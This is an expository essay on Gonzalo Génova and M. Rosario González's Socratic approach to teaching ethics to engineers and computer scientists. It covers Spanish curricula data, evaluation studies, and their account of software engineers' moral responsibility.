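# Gonzalo Génova and M. Rosario González on teaching ethics to engineers and computer scientists

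## Why do Génova and González want engineers to study philosophy?

Gonzalo Génova and María del Rosario González are Spanish academics who write together about how engineers and computer scientists should learn ethics. Génova works in the computer science department of Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, and González in the department of educational studies of Universidad Complutense de Madrid. They believe that engineers need practice in philosophical reasoning about right and wrong, and that knowing the profession's rules cannot replace it. They based a university course on this idea, taught it in Spain and Chile, and later applied the idea to the ethics of artificial intelligence.

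### The authors

Génova took a degree in telecommunications engineering at Universidad Politécnica de Madrid in 1992, a degree in philosophy at the University of Navarra in 1996 and a doctorate in computer engineering at Carlos III in 2003, according to the biography published with *Ethics for machines* (2019), Génova's seminar in Pamplona. Much of Génova's research is outside ethics, in modelling languages and in requirements engineering, which involves stating what a piece of software must do. González holds a degree (1996) and a doctorate (2004) in philosophy and educational sciences. In *Ethics for Engineers*, the description of their course, Génova and González call her approach phenomenological and personalistic, which roughly means that it starts from experience as people live it and from the worth of each person.

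Génova and González were working together before the Chilean courses. In 2007 they published a study of ethical education for software engineers in *Science and Engineering Ethics* with Anabel Fraga, a colleague of Génova's. Génova spent the academic year 2013–2014 in Santiago de Chile, teaching and doing research at the Pontifical Catholic University, Andrés Bello National University and the University of Santiago. González has taught philosophy of education at the University of Santiago. *Teaching Ethics to Engineers* (Génova and González, 2016), which reports on the course, lists her affiliation as the Catholic University's Institute of Philosophy. Génova won an "Open Reason" award for teaching in 2018. *Cuentos robóticos como recurso didáctico para enseñar ética a ingenieros informáticos* (Génova Fuster and González Martín, 2022) describes how the two use a science-fiction story in class.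 The library group Consorcio Madroño's publication list for Génova also includes two joint articles on machines and ethics, from 2022 and 2023.

### Ethics, law and professional codes

Law consists of rules that a state enacts and enforces. Ethics is reasoning about what it is good or right to do, whether or not a law covers the case. In the opening piece of *Ética y revolución digital* (2021), a special issue of the Spanish journal *Diecisiete*, Txetxu Ausín and Margarita Robles Carrillo treat law and ethics as different instruments that depend heavily on each other. In the same issue, Génova and Rafael Miñano, who teaches computing students at Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, explain why an engineer needs more than the law. Information technology changes so fast that legal responses and public reflection tend to come late, so engineers have to be able to find a responsible answer themselves.

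A code of ethics is a profession's written statement of its members' duties. The code of Spain's technical telecommunications engineers, for instance, requires them to accept only work they are qualified to do. In *The Value of Applied Ethics in Engineering Studies*, Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi (2024) follow the philosopher Michael Davis in saying that codes guide members, help prevent misconduct, give outsiders a standard for judging professionals, and shape professionals' self-image. Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi consider codes necessary but insufficient, since a person can comply mechanically and never ask what would be good, or best. Génova and González start from much the same complaint. They describe their course as "not so much about the professional deontology of the engineer" as about ethics explained to someone with an engineer's mentality.

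Older disagreements about what makes an act right lie behind any code of ethics. Agencia SINC's *Científicos reclaman una educación ética en la ingeniería informática* (2008), a news report on Génova and González's study with Fraga, describes the two positions they compared. Consequentialism holds that the goodness of an action lies in its results. Deontologism, their word for what is usually called deontology in English, holds that an action is right or wrong in itself, regardless of its results.

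Between 1803 and 1806 a Spanish expedition carried smallpox vaccine to the Americas in the bodies of orphan children. Peña Martín, García Berdonés and Castillo Sánchez put this case to first-year engineering students at Málaga, as they report in *Consideraciones sobre la competencia de ética en ingeniería* (2025). Someone who judges by results will point to the many thousands, perhaps millions, of lives saved. Someone who follows Kant will answer that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Génova complained to SINC that the debate too often turns into caricature, with fanatics on one side and people without scruples on the other. He and González favor moderate deontologism, which lets consequences count but forbids some acts against human dignity.

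### The engineer's mentality

Génova and González think engineering students in particular find this kind of argument hard because of the engineer's mentality. They write in their course description that, for this mentality, the real is what one can touch and measure, the model of rational thinking is mathematical deduction, and the best results come from following standard procedures.

These habits suit technical work. Someone who designs a bridge should measure the loads, derive the stresses and follow the tested method. But the habits fail when a student applies them to a question such as whether a company may sell its users' location data. No instrument can measure the wrong done to a user who never hears of the sale, and there are no agreed axioms from which to derive the answer. If the company has a procedure for such cases, whoever wrote it had to settle the moral question first.

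Miñano and Génova write in Diecisiete that students on technical degrees feel uncomfortable with the ambiguity of ethical and social matters, and generally distrust any kind of rationality other than their own as arbitrary or as an ideological imposition. Miñano and Génova reply that an algorithm cannot derive ethical decisions from codes and principles, because someone still has to judge whether a rule fits the case and which rule gives way when two conflict. They conclude that future engineers, who cannot avoid making such judgments, should learn to reason in a way that goes beyond logical deduction.

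In 2008, González told Agencia SINC about two prejudices among computing students: that everything in ethics is a matter of opinion, and that professional ethics consists of prohibitions or barriers. Both fit the later diagnosis quite well. Someone who counts only measurement and proof as knowledge will see everything else as a matter of taste, and someone who trusts standard procedures will expect ethics to be another procedure, mostly a list of things not to do.

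Génova and González argued that ethics is basically positive and creative, a search for new ways of doing good. González added that it does not limit freedom, and that through it people become masters of themselves. Miñano and Génova later wrote that ethical criteria in design can create value and drive innovation, although students expect them only to be a constraint. Peña Martín and colleagues give their students an example from the University of Málaga, where engineers had a purely technical plan to diagnose neurological diseases by applying AI to measurements of rapid eye movements. After remarks from Cuban colleagues, the engineers redesigned the project around conditions in Cuba and added three more of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals to its requirements.

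This answer deals with the second prejudice better than with the first, because a student can accept that ethics is creative and still insist that what counts as "good" is a matter of taste. To answer that objection, Génova and González need to show that some moral positions are better reasoned than others. The 2007 study partly does this by rejecting the extreme forms of both consequentialism and deontologism as neither rational nor practicable. The rest is left to the Socratic course, in which the lecturers question students about what they already believe.

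The diagnosis is a teachers' observation, and the course description gives no figures to support it. It also seems truer of students than of working engineers, who regularly trade safety against cost and interpret vague requirements. Miñano and Génova partly concede this when they write that ethics, like engineering, cannot confine itself to closed problems and must search creatively for solutions. If they are right, an ethics teacher could start from engineering design, where students already meet problems with no single correct answer, and students would need a smaller change in thinking than the talk of a "mentality" suggests.

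Génova and González worry more that engineers without this education will be used by others than that they will be rogues. In the 2008 report, they say that without solid ethical training specific to the profession, the engineer becomes "a mere depersonalised technical instrument" in other people's hands. The course description repeats this worry, specifically about engineers becoming instruments of the market and companies.

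### A course of its own, or ethics inside technical subjects

When SINC interviewed Génova, Carlos III was about to open new computing degrees that would teach professional ethics in every subject. He called this indispensable, but he thought ethics was important enough to deserve specific and rigorous intellectual treatment, so the university should also offer a subject devoted to it. He held the same position in 2021.

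There is a serious case for doing without the separate subject. Harvard's Embedded Ethics programme changes existing computing courses rather than adding new ones, so that students learn to spot and reason about ethical implications while they learn to build algorithms and interactive systems. This approach needs no new slot in the timetable, and a question about privacy is concrete to someone who has just designed the database. A separate subject may also encourage other staff to regard ethics as another department's job. *Pensamiento crítico, ética, y responsabilidad profesional en primer curso de grado*, by Martí Campoy, Mateo Pla and Giménez Carbó, presents activities of this kind from a first-year subject on computer fundamentals at Universitat Politècnica de València. Some of the argument comes from Miñano and Génova themselves, who recommend the Harvard programme as a good reference,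 want students to see ethics as intrinsic to professional work, and warn against ethics teaching that is isolated and depends on the initiative of individual lecturers.

In Diecisiete, Génova and González reply mainly that the syllabuses of ordinary technical subjects are too full to leave room for reflection, critical analysis or debate. Citing a 2018 conference paper they wrote with Sara Román and Eloy Portillo, they argue that a separate subject offers time and depth, contact with social problems and the people who deal with them, and space to try new ways of teaching. They want technical subjects, business subjects and the final-year project to then cover their own ethical questions, and lecturers to include this in the requirements students must meet.

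Génova and González's account of the engineer's mentality provides another, probably stronger, reason. They say the teacher's priority is to confront, from the beginning, students' difficulty in recognising the value of ethical and philosophical thinking. A lecturer who adds a case on biased data to an algorithms class can teach students to notice bias, but their idea of what counts as a good argument won't change unless someone in the class also questions it. A whole subject may not be the only way to do this, since a philosopher could join the algorithms class.

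Both arrangements raise the question of who should teach. Miñano and Génova observe that universities give ethics to lecturers with a technical, legal or philosophical background. They say each background contributes something necessary, but hardly anyone has all three. Hiring rules and departmental boundaries make joint teaching difficult.

### What Spanish universities teach

The demand for ethics is official. The government's guidelines for computing degrees require students to understand the ethical and professional responsibility of their work, and Universitat de València repeats that wording in a course guide for 2026–27. Delivery is patchier. *Las implicaciones sociales de la práctica de la ingeniería* (2022), an article from the University of Valladolid, notes that professional societies and accreditation bodies ask for humanities in engineers' training and that universities have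 been deficient in providing them. Miñano put numbers on the gap in 2019 by reading the subject guides of computing and industrial engineering degrees at 25 Spanish universities. He and Génova report the results in Diecisiete:

| Share of degrees that | Computing | Industrial engineering |
|---|---|---|
| name ethical competences among their aims | 100% | 80% |
| mention ethics in the syllabus of any subject | 80% | 50% |
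| have a separate subject on ethical, social or legal aspects | 80% | about 33% |
| make that subject compulsory | almost 65% | 20% |

These figures give some support to Génova and González's side of the dispute. Where separate subjects are common, a stated aim to teach ethics more often leads to ethics on the syllabus. In computing the two shares are equal, although Miñano and Génova do not say that they concern the same degrees. Embedding does happen, since roughly one industrial degree in six has ethics on a syllabus but no separate subject for it. But subject guides record what lecturers plan to teach, so the figures do not show which arrangement makes students reason better.

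A separate subject does not guarantee philosophy either. Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi reviewed AI-related engineering degrees at Spain's fifty public universities and found that 19 offered subjects whose titles suggest ethical reflection. Of 44 such subjects, they classed 30 as deontological, meaning centred on professional duties and codes, and seven as applied ethics. The other seven had "ethics" in the name only; several of these teach ethical hacking, which is breaking into computer systems with permission to test their security. The counts are approximate, because the percentages in their chart fit a total of 48. At Génova's university, they list one subject under applied ethics, on robotics, and five entries under professional duties, nearly all with "legal and ethical aspects" or a similar phrase in the title.

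Some of their borderline classifications are debatable. They count "Ethical and social aspects", which Miñano teaches at Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, as a deontological subject. According to the 2025–26 guide to the university's *Aspectos Eticos Y Sociales*, students should make decisions in line with professional codes, but they should also understand how technology affects human rights, welfare and the environment. Even if a few subjects were reclassified, most of what Spanish engineering students are taught as ethics would still be rules and law.

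The time universities give to ethics varies widely. Computing students at La Laguna take a compulsory second-year subject of six European credits, according to the guide to Universidad de La Laguna's *Código Deontológico y Aspectos Legales* (2025). Each credit represents 25 to 30 hours of student work, so the subject takes at least 150 hours, though its title refers to a professional code and legal matters. The telecommunications school at Málaga devotes six hours of class to ethics and the Sustainable Development Goals together, as part of a first-year orientation subject.

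Peña Martín and colleagues, who teach those six hours and describe themselves as technologists and not philosophers, acknowledge that they aim more for awareness than knowledge. They spend half the time on finding reliable information and on a debate, and can do little more with the code of the students' future profession than mention a few articles and urge students to read the rest. They warn the class against judging other periods by present-day morals, using the death penalty as an example, and then briefly explain utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. A student who arrives convinced that ethics is all opinion could easily take the warning as confirmation, and in six hours the lecturers have little chance to find out. About 80% of students attend and nearly all pass, but the lecturers write that only graduates' long-term conduct will show whether the students acquired the competence.

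## How does the Socratic course work, and what shows that it does?

Génova and González built their course for students who arrive believing that ethics is all opinion. By 2016 they had taught it four times, at three universities in Spain and Chile. Their report on the course starts with what the students already understood about philosophy and ethics, because Génova and González wanted to reach philosophical reflection from the engineers' own way of thinking. The paper's keywords include Socratic dialogue, an online discussion forum and "fundamental experiences", a phrase that fits González's phenomenological approach. A forum suits this kind of teaching because a lecturer or classmate can compare a student's claim with something the same student wrote two weeks earlier.

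The course's full title is "Ethics for Engineers: between survival and dignity". In their course description, Génova and González write that engineering makes the world habitable and also creates new ways of inhabiting it, which can change how people live and what they are. "Survival" seems to refer to making the world habitable, and "dignity" to the standard by which students should judge the new ways of inhabiting it. The lecturers want engineers who can combine scientific, technical and ethical knowledge, feel responsible for their professional work, and can recognise "the sacredness of every human being".

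A University of California (UC) catalogue for 2024–25 lists Génova and González's course as one that UC students can take in English at Carlos III's engineering school in Leganés. The class discusses what is ethical, what is legal and who decides. Its main topics are algorithmic fairness, the rationality of ethics, and how engineers can keep their integrity within complex systems and organisations.

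### The elenchus

Génova and González say that the course has an underlying Socratic structure. In the Socratic method, the teacher asks questions that lead students to examine, and where needed revise, what they believe. Its central procedure is the elenchus, which begins when a speaker makes a claim. The questioner asks about related matters, rather than attacking the claim directly, and collects further statements that the speaker accepts. The questioner then shows that these statements and the first claim cannot all be true, so the speaker has to give up at least one of them.

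Plato's dialogue *Gorgias* has an example that would suit an engineering school. Gorgias, who teaches rhetoric, says that a pupil may use the skill unjustly, and that nobody should then blame the teacher, just as nobody should blame a boxing instructor whose pupil hits his own father. Socrates asks whether a pupil who does not know what is just will learn it from Gorgias. Gorgias says yes, and agrees that whoever has learned what is just is a just person, and that a just person never wants to act unjustly. It follows that no pupil of Gorgias could misuse rhetoric, which contradicts his earlier claim that one might.

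Before pressing the point, Socrates says he is the sort of person who is "just as glad, mind you, to be refuted as to refute" (458a), a line Génova and González quote. He even thinks it better to be refuted, since being freed from a false belief is a greater good than freeing someone else from one. The method therefore requires that the lecturer, too, can lose the argument, because otherwise the lecturer is only using questions to deliver a lecture.

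The following classroom exchange is invented. A student begins with the prejudice that González described to SINC, that everything in ethics is a matter of opinion. The lecturer asks what this means. The student explains that no moral view is more correct than any other, just as nobody is wrong to prefer tea to coffee. The lecturer then asks about a law that bars people of one race from the public universities, and the student calls it unjust. The lecturer asks whether the legislators who voted for it, and who think it perfectly just, are mistaken. The student says they obviously are. The lecturer points out that if ethics is only a matter of opinion, the legislators cannot be mistaken.

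The student can resolve this inconsistency in several ways. The simplest is to drop the opening claim and accept that some moral judgments are better than others. Another is to withdraw the charge against the legislators and say only "I dislike this law". That is consistent, but telling an excluded applicant that the law wrongs her would then only report the student's own taste. A third is to say that "unjust" means "against the standards of my society". The lecturer will then ask about a society whose standards favour the law, and about the few people there who campaign against it. By the student's definition, those campaigners are wrong to call the law unjust as long as their society's standards favour it.

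A student who has read some philosophy could hold out longer by replying that calling the legislators "mistaken" only expresses strong disapproval. Philosophers call this view expressivism, and a contradiction about one law does not refute it. The elenchus can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not which belief is false, and two people with consistent beliefs can still disagree. For example, someone who judges only by results and someone who follows Kant could both stay consistent under long questioning about the orphans who carried the smallpox vaccine. So the method can change the mind of a student who thinks that reasons have no place in ethics, but it does not by itself establish Génova and González's moderate deontologism.

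The Socratic course suits engineers because even students who distrust every kind of reasoning except their own accept that a contradiction means something has gone wrong. They know this from proofs, and from specifications with two requirements that no system could meet together. The lecturer can start with this standard, which the students already apply to their technical work, without introducing a special "philosophical" one.

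### A robot with a conscience

For computing students, Génova Fuster and González Martín added a short science-fiction story, "Robotic Dilemmas", about a robot with an artificial "mind". They use it to ask what moral conscience is (roughly, a person's capacity to judge their own acts as right or wrong). The students read, comment on and discuss the story. The robot is a clever choice of hero because readers would take a human character's conscience for granted. Computing students already know what instructions are, and here they have to ask what else a robot would need to have a conscience.

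Génova Fuster and González Martín observed that their students came to understand some fundamental ethical notions more deeply. This is their own impression, and they did not compare the class with one taught without the story. Andersson and Brodin (2026), in *Untold Stories of Future Engineers*, studied a similar idea more closely. They followed nine engineering students through an elective at a Swedish university in which a literary scholar led five workshops on works of fiction, followed by four assignments. They observed the workshops, read the students' written work, and interviewed the teacher and four of the students.

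The students thought seriously about what guides human behaviour and how technology affects society, but they rarely connected this with their own future profession. Andersson and Brodin attribute this partly to the teaching and the choice of fiction, and partly to the students' existing expectations of engineering work. They conclude that students may need targeted help to relate the story to themselves and their job. Socratic questioning could provide that help, for instance if the lecturer asks who would be accountable for the robot's decisions and whether anyone in the room would have agreed to build it. The Swedish study had nine students, six of whom finished the course, so it can show that students sometimes fail to make this connection but not how common that is.

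### What the evidence supports

As evidence that the course as a whole works, Génova and González offer student opinion surveys and their own assessment. Both are worth having, since an elective that students hate will not last long. But the surveys measure how students received the course, and a student can enjoy a discussion and feel changed by it without reasoning any better a week later.

Kipman, Rossi and Canedo (2026), in *Ethical Literacy in Computing Education under the Pressure of Generative AI*, give a reason to distrust students' own estimates. They surveyed 56 computing students at the University of Brasília, who mostly felt well prepared to assess the social impact of their work, although many reported little formal teaching on the subject. They also interviewed 31 computing educators, who mostly saw low ethical maturity in students about to enter the profession. The educators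 gave a general impression and did not grade those 56 students, so either group could be wrong, but confidence and competence clearly need to be measured separately.

Such measurements are fairly rare in this field. *Neuroethics and the Teaching of Ethics in University Engineering Programs* reviews 57 articles published between 1996 and 2024. It classifies 40 as being about the need for ethics training and only 17 as being about how to teach it.

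A better test appears in *Strategies for Teaching Professional Ethics to IT Engineering Degree Students*, by Rafael Miñano (Génova's co-author in Diecisiete), Uruburu and colleagues. They measured what first-year computing students at Universidad Politécnica de Madrid could do before and after a short block of ethics teaching in 2013–14. On the first day each student read about a professional dilemma, identified the ethical issues, analysed the situation and proposed a decision. The students then had four hours of class on professional ethics and two codes, two hours of small-group work on dilemmas, and an individual piece of homework. At the end they analysed a dilemma again. The researchers scored each of the three parts (issues, analysis and decision) from 1 to 4.

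| Average score | First semester, before | After | Second semester, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the issues | 1.94 | 2.77 | 1.90 | 2.71 |
| Analysing them | 1.95 | 2.75 | 2.03 | 2.52 |
| Deciding | 2.20 | 2.84 | 2.22 | 2.90 |
| Total (3 to 12) | 6.09 | 8.34 | 6.15 | 8.13 |

Of the 299 students enrolled, 190 took part, 80 in the first semester and 110 in the second. Of these 190, 47 improved on all three parts and 17 improved on none. These are large gains for six hours of class. To check whether the gains came from repeating the same case, Miñano and colleagues used two dilemmas in the second semester, so that some students met the same case twice and others met a new one. Students who repeated a case had no significant advantage.

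Without a control group, other doubts remain. The first test did not count towards students' marks, but the last was part of an exam, so they had more reason to try. They had also seen the scoring criteria and a model solution with their homework, and could consult the codes during the final test. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing what a good answer looks like, which is worth learning but is less than better judgment.

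Two of Miñano and colleagues' findings bear on the Socratic course. In the second semester, the 61 students who used the professional codes well gained 2.44 points in total, compared with 1.39 for the 49 who used them poorly or not at all. Miñano and colleagues take this as support for teaching with codes at an introductory level. It could equally mean that abler or keener students did better at both, but it should discourage anyone from assuming that codes hinder reasoning. Students also improved least in analysis overall. The researchers noticed that students found it hard to reflect and to consider other points of view, and were more anxious to give the lecturer a solution. This looks a lot like the engineer's mentality, and it is the weakness that Socratic questioning addresses most directly.

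However, the scoring would not measure everything Génova and González care about. A student could name every value in conflict, consider everyone affected, cite the right articles of the code, and still be convinced that ethics is only opinion.

A more recent study from Virginia Tech in the United States concerns effects that last beyond the exam. In *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students' priorities*, Mazzola, Roy and Edwards (2026) surveyed 65 people who had taken the graduate elective "Engineering Ethics and the Public" between 2010 and 2020, and 68 from the same graduate programme who had not. The elective relies on real cases, above all the lead-contaminated drinking water in Washington and in Flint, Michigan, which its teachers had helped to expose.

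The course's alumni ranked "interactions with people whose lives you may impact" fourth among nine things that make a career satisfying, while the other respondents ranked it sixth. Both groups ranked ethical behaviour near the top, with no clear difference between them. The alumni thought a larger share of their colleagues were unethical (a median of 25%, against 15%). They were also more likely to say that they had knowingly behaved unethically themselves (35%, against 13%).

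That last figure shows how hard it is to measure people's conduct by asking them about it. Perhaps the course made people better at recognising their own wrongdoing, or more willing to admit it. The course could also have attracted or produced worse engineers, which seems unlikely, but a survey cannot rule it out. Mazzola and colleagues acknowledge that students chose the course and that nobody measured their attitudes beforehand. They made about 45 comparisons without deciding in advance which ones mattered. They also have ties to the course, since Edwards helped create it and Mazzola was one of the 65 alumni who answered. The difference in priorities was concentrated among the students of 2018–20, who took the course most recently and after the teachers had added historical material on Nazi Germany and other cases. Either a better syllabus or earlier students' fading memories could explain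 this pattern.

The Madrid study therefore provides stronger evidence of change, though only over a few months and on a written exercise. The American study covers participants' working lives, but it doesn't separate the effect of the course from the effect of who signed up for it. Neither study tested a course like Génova and González's, and their own surveys don't provide the missing evidence, so the case for the Socratic course still rests mainly on their argument about the engineer's mentality.

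### Whose conclusion is it?

The lecturer picks the questions, and that choice can steer the student's conclusions. In the constructed exchange, the lecturer chose a racist law because almost every student will condemn it. A lecturer with the opposite aim could have asked about burial customs or table manners and strengthened the same student's view that morals are local habits. Génova and González also have definite convictions. They hope students will recognise the sacredness of every human being, so they have some idea of where the discussion should end.

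The same worry applies to another Socratic course. *Enchantin medical students with bioethics* describes Socratic teaching in small groups at the Universidad de Chile as a non-hierarchical debate between teacher and students, and in the same sentence promises the student's "conversion" by the end of the course. This raises the question of what happens to a student who has not converted by then, especially if the same teacher gives the marks.

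Génova and González can reply that each step of an elenchus needs the student's agreement. A student who thinks a premise is false can refuse it, which is harder to do during a lecture. They also distinguish teaching from pressing a view on someone. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, write that machines could be taught ethics if teaching were only programming, training or indoctrinating, and ethics were only following a code of conduct. They clearly want their own teaching to be more than that.

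The reply is good but incomplete, because the right to refuse a premise does little to help a nineteen-year-old who cannot yet see where the questions lead. Marking can help. Miñano and colleagues tell assessors to look at the reasoning more than the final solution, although even their scheme gives the lowest mark for a decision that contradicts "the most elementary ethical principles". A lecturer could also have students question the lecturer's own position, and sometimes lose the argument in front of them.

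### Questions, cases and content

The usual alternative to philosophical discussion is the case study, in which students read about an engineer in a difficult position and debate what the engineer should do. Lawlor (2021), who teaches applied ethics at the University of Leeds, argues in *Teaching engineering ethics* that engineering schools rely on it too heavily. Lawlor has in mind sessions where students mostly talk to each other and do little or no work before or after. These sessions focus on one person's choice and tend to leave out the institutions around that person. They also have little content, because students bring only what they already know.

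Lawlor uses climate change as an example. In a statement of principles, Britain's engineering bodies told engineers to minimise harm to future generations. An engineer who rejects climate science, and so thinks carbon emissions harm nobody, can fully accept that principle without changing anything. A student with this view needs to be taught climate science.

This criticism also applies to the Socratic course. Questions can reveal a conflict between a student's beliefs, but they cannot supply facts the student has never heard. The elenchus works well on the unjust law because everyone in the room already knows enough about racism. It would work less well on a biased credit-scoring system if nobody there knew how such systems use postcodes.

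Lawlor recommends the mixture that philosophy departments generally use: reading, lectures, discussion and assessed work such as essays. Discussion is better when students have read something first. Lectures also help if the worry is that teachers steer students towards a view, since students can see which view the lecturer is defending and look up the other side. Génova and González could adopt most of this without giving up anything important, and the separate subject they want would have enough time for it. But Lawlor has argued against teaching moral theories in professional ethics, whereas Génova and González think engineers should understand the dispute between ethics based on consequences and ethics based on duties.

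### What happens at work

An engineer may know that a product is unsafe and still approve it, because a manager wants it shipped on Friday and the engineer has a mortgage to pay. *Toward the understanding of the human* (2022), an article on engineers in Chile, notes that ethics is especially problematic for young engineers because of the tension between efficiency and social responsibility. A seminar doesn't reproduce these pressures well, and a student may even get a better mark for disagreeing with the lecturer.

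The recent version of Génova and González's course does cover strategies for keeping one's integrity in complex organisations. Engineers also need to recognise a wrong before they can resist it, and they cannot always rely on a code of ethics for that. Practice under realistic conditions probably helps more. The Virginia Tech alumni said their most meaningful assignment was a role-play in which they acted as the heads of government agencies and had to deal publicly with ethical dilemmas during a water crisis.

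Lawlor doubts that training individuals is the best answer, and thinks it is unrealistic to produce "superhuman engineers" who can say no under intense pressure without support. An engineer is in a much stronger position if the profession would strike off anyone who did what the employer is asking, because the employer then cannot simply find another engineer to do it. That threat is weak in Britain, because a 2016 report that Lawlor cites estimated that fewer than 15% of engineers were registered, and there are few restrictions on what the rest may do. Lawlor would teach students these facts and ask them what a profession is for, hoping that some of them will later reform their own.

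## What is a software engineer responsible for?

Génova, González and Fraga examined what software engineers are responsible for in *Ethical Responsibility of the Software Engineer*, a paper for a June 2006 workshop in Luxembourg that appeared in volume 240 of the CEUR Workshop Proceedings. They developed it into a 2007 article, *Ethical Education in Software Engineering*. They left aside topics such as privacy and intellectual property and asked who is responsible, and who should pay, when faulty software harms people. They answer that engineers are responsible for the direct consequences of their work that they could reasonably foresee, and that some acts are wrong however good the results.

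### Role, cause, morality and law

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Parents may not abandon their children, and a tester has to test. People cannot escape this kind of responsibility by doing nothing, because failing to respond is also a way of responding. Causal responsibility runs backwards from a result to the actions or omissions that produced it. Since every event has many causes, people usually look for the abnormal one. When a forest burns down, they blame the person who lit a bonfire and the firefighters who failed to react, not the oxygen in the air.

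The two kinds are connected, since the firefighters' omission counts only because putting out fires was their job. The same holds in a software project, where requirements engineers, architects, designers, testers and project managers all contribute to the product. Génova and colleagues therefore want responsibility to be clearly divided among these roles. Otherwise, each person can point to something somebody else should have done.

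They also distinguish accountability, their word for moral responsibility, from liability, which is legal responsibility. A company may build a program honestly, make every reasonable effort to assure its quality and follow the highest standards, and the program may still fail and hurt someone. The law may then make the company pay even though nobody did anything wrong. In general, though, they think moral responsibility is broader than legal responsibility, because making every moral duty a legal one would make life unbearably regulated.

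### Rules and consequences

To decide who did wrong, one needs a view of what makes an act wrong. Génova and colleagues arrange the possible views in a row:

| Position | What makes an act right | Could good enough results justify any kind of act? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules without consequences (extreme deontologism) | Following the correct rules, whatever happens | No |
| Rules with consequences (moderate deontologism) | Following rules, some of which can give way when the consequences provide a good reason | No, some acts are always wrong |
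| Consequences with rules (moderate consequentialism) | Producing the best results, with rules for which results count and how to value them | Yes |
| Consequences without rules (extreme consequentialism) | Producing the best results | Yes |

Génova and González reject rules made without considering consequences. They argue that to act is to produce effects, so we cannot describe the act a rule covers without mentioning some effect. For example, "Do not murder" forbids causing a death.

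This is true, but it refutes very few people. Kant argued that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. He knew that a lie causes a false belief, but he denied that the further effect on the friend could make the lie permissible. Someone can consistently care about the effects that define an act and ignore all the later ones. Génova's complaint about caricature partly applies to this argument too.

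Génova and González give three arguments against judging acts by their consequences alone, without rules. First, the effects of an act go on without limit, so nobody can wait for all of them before judging it. Second, even with a cut-off date, predictions of the effects are unreliable, and much depends on other people's free choices. Third, and most important in their view, a list of consequences does not show which ones are good, so the instruction to "produce the best results" leaves that question unanswered.

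A consequentialist can answer the first two by judging acts by their expected results. Suppose a team is replacing an ambulance service's dispatch program. If it ships tonight, there is a 5% chance of a failure that delays 200 calls, so the expected number of delayed calls is 0.05 × 200 = 10. If it tests for two more weeks, the chance of that failure falls to 1%, which gives 2 expected delays, and the old program will delay 4 calls in the meantime, for a total of 6. On these figures the team should wait, although nobody knows what will happen.

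Génova and colleagues could fairly object that, in a complex system, the 5% may be little better than a guess. But a moderate deontologist also needs a rough estimate of that risk to judge whether shipping tonight is reckless. Génova and colleagues accept this, since they say that both moderate positions rely on foreseeable consequences. The unpredictability of software is therefore a problem for both, and it gives an engineer no reason to prefer moderate deontologism to moderate consequentialism.

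Génova and colleagues are right in their third argument that consequentialists need a theory of value, for example that suffering is bad and happiness is good. Such a theory is a standard for judging results, not a rule of conduct such as "never lie". Génova and colleagues conflate the two when they write in a footnote that consequentialism needs "a set of values or rules". If having a theory of value is enough to make someone a moderate, then nearly every real consequentialist is a moderate, and the argument against extreme consequentialism does not apply to them.

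### Acts that are always wrong

The choice between the two moderate positions therefore depends on whether any acts are wrong whatever their results. Génova and colleagues say that a true consequentialist weighs everything, so an act that is bad in one situation can be good in another. A moderate deontologist considers results but does not weigh human dignity against them.

Génova and González insist that the choice between ethical theories makes a practical difference. They disagree with Donald Gotterbarn, a computer ethicist who treated the theories as different ways of describing essentially the same conduct. They give no software example, but a hypothetical one is a hospital that wants to test an experimental dosing program on patients without telling them, expecting the trial to save more lives than it takes. A moderate consequentialist could approve if the expected benefits outweighed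 the harms, including the damage to trust if the secret got out. A moderate deontologist would refuse to build the program because it treats the patients merely as a means, which is also a Kantian's objection to using orphans to carry the smallpox vaccine.

The boundary is less sharp than they suggest, though. Rule consequentialists believe that people should follow whichever rules would have the best results if everyone followed them. They may well decide that a ban on secret medical experiments does the most good if nobody makes exceptions, and would then refuse the hospital just as firmly. Génova and colleagues mention this kind of consequentialism in a footnote and set it aside as irrelevant to their argument. It seems quite relevant, because it means the two sides can support the same absolute rule for different reasons.

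Génova and González rely mainly on human dignity here, but they decline to define it. They say only that it has to do with the uniqueness of every human being, who is valuable in himself or herself, and that our understanding of it has improved over history and should go on improving. They call a rule "absolute" if people may not trade it off against benefits, and they do not claim to know such rules perfectly. This is a good answer to anyone who accuses them of claiming infallibility, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to decide whether software that times warehouse workers' toilet breaks harms their dignity or is merely unpleasant.

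Catastrophes are a harder problem. Suppose an attacker will flood a town unless an engineer shuts off one patient's ventilator. Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, think that a rule against killing the innocent holds only until the stakes become high enough. Larry Alexander, also a legal philosopher, objects that any threshold is arbitrary, because it is hard to see why killing one person should be wrong to save 999 people but right to save 1,000. Philosophers often call the threshold view "moderate deontology", but Génova and colleagues' "moderate deontologism" has no threshold, since they say that no indirect benefit can compensate for breaking an absolute rule.

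That avoids Alexander's objection, but they have to accept that the engineer should let the town flood. Their best reply is that the engineer would kill the patient, whereas it is the attacker who floods the town. They hold people responsible only for direct consequences, and the flood is a direct consequence of the attacker's action. However, they also count the consequences of omissions, as with the firefighters, so they would still need to explain why failing to save the town is not the same kind of omission.

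### Direct and foreseeable consequences

Most engineers will never face such a choice. They are more likely to ship a program with a bug. Génova and colleagues argue that nobody can predict everything a complex software system will do, or reasonably carry responsibility for all the effects of an act. Engineers have a limited capacity to act, so their responsibility should be limited too. Otherwise, others will blame them arbitrarily. A team may be responsible for delivering a new system late, but not for the failures of the old system it was meant to replace.

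Génova and colleagues limit engineers' responsibility to consequences that are both direct and reasonably foreseeable. They also expect engineers to make an effort to predict what their work will do. They would lift the moral responsibility from an engineer who honestly failed to predict a harm, and reduce the legal penalty. But an engineer can be honest and still careless. For example, someone who never thought about leap years did not mean any harm, but any competent colleague would have thought of them. Génova and colleagues say that their principle does not excuse a bad prediction, so presumably honesty is a defence only for engineers who also made a reasonable effort.

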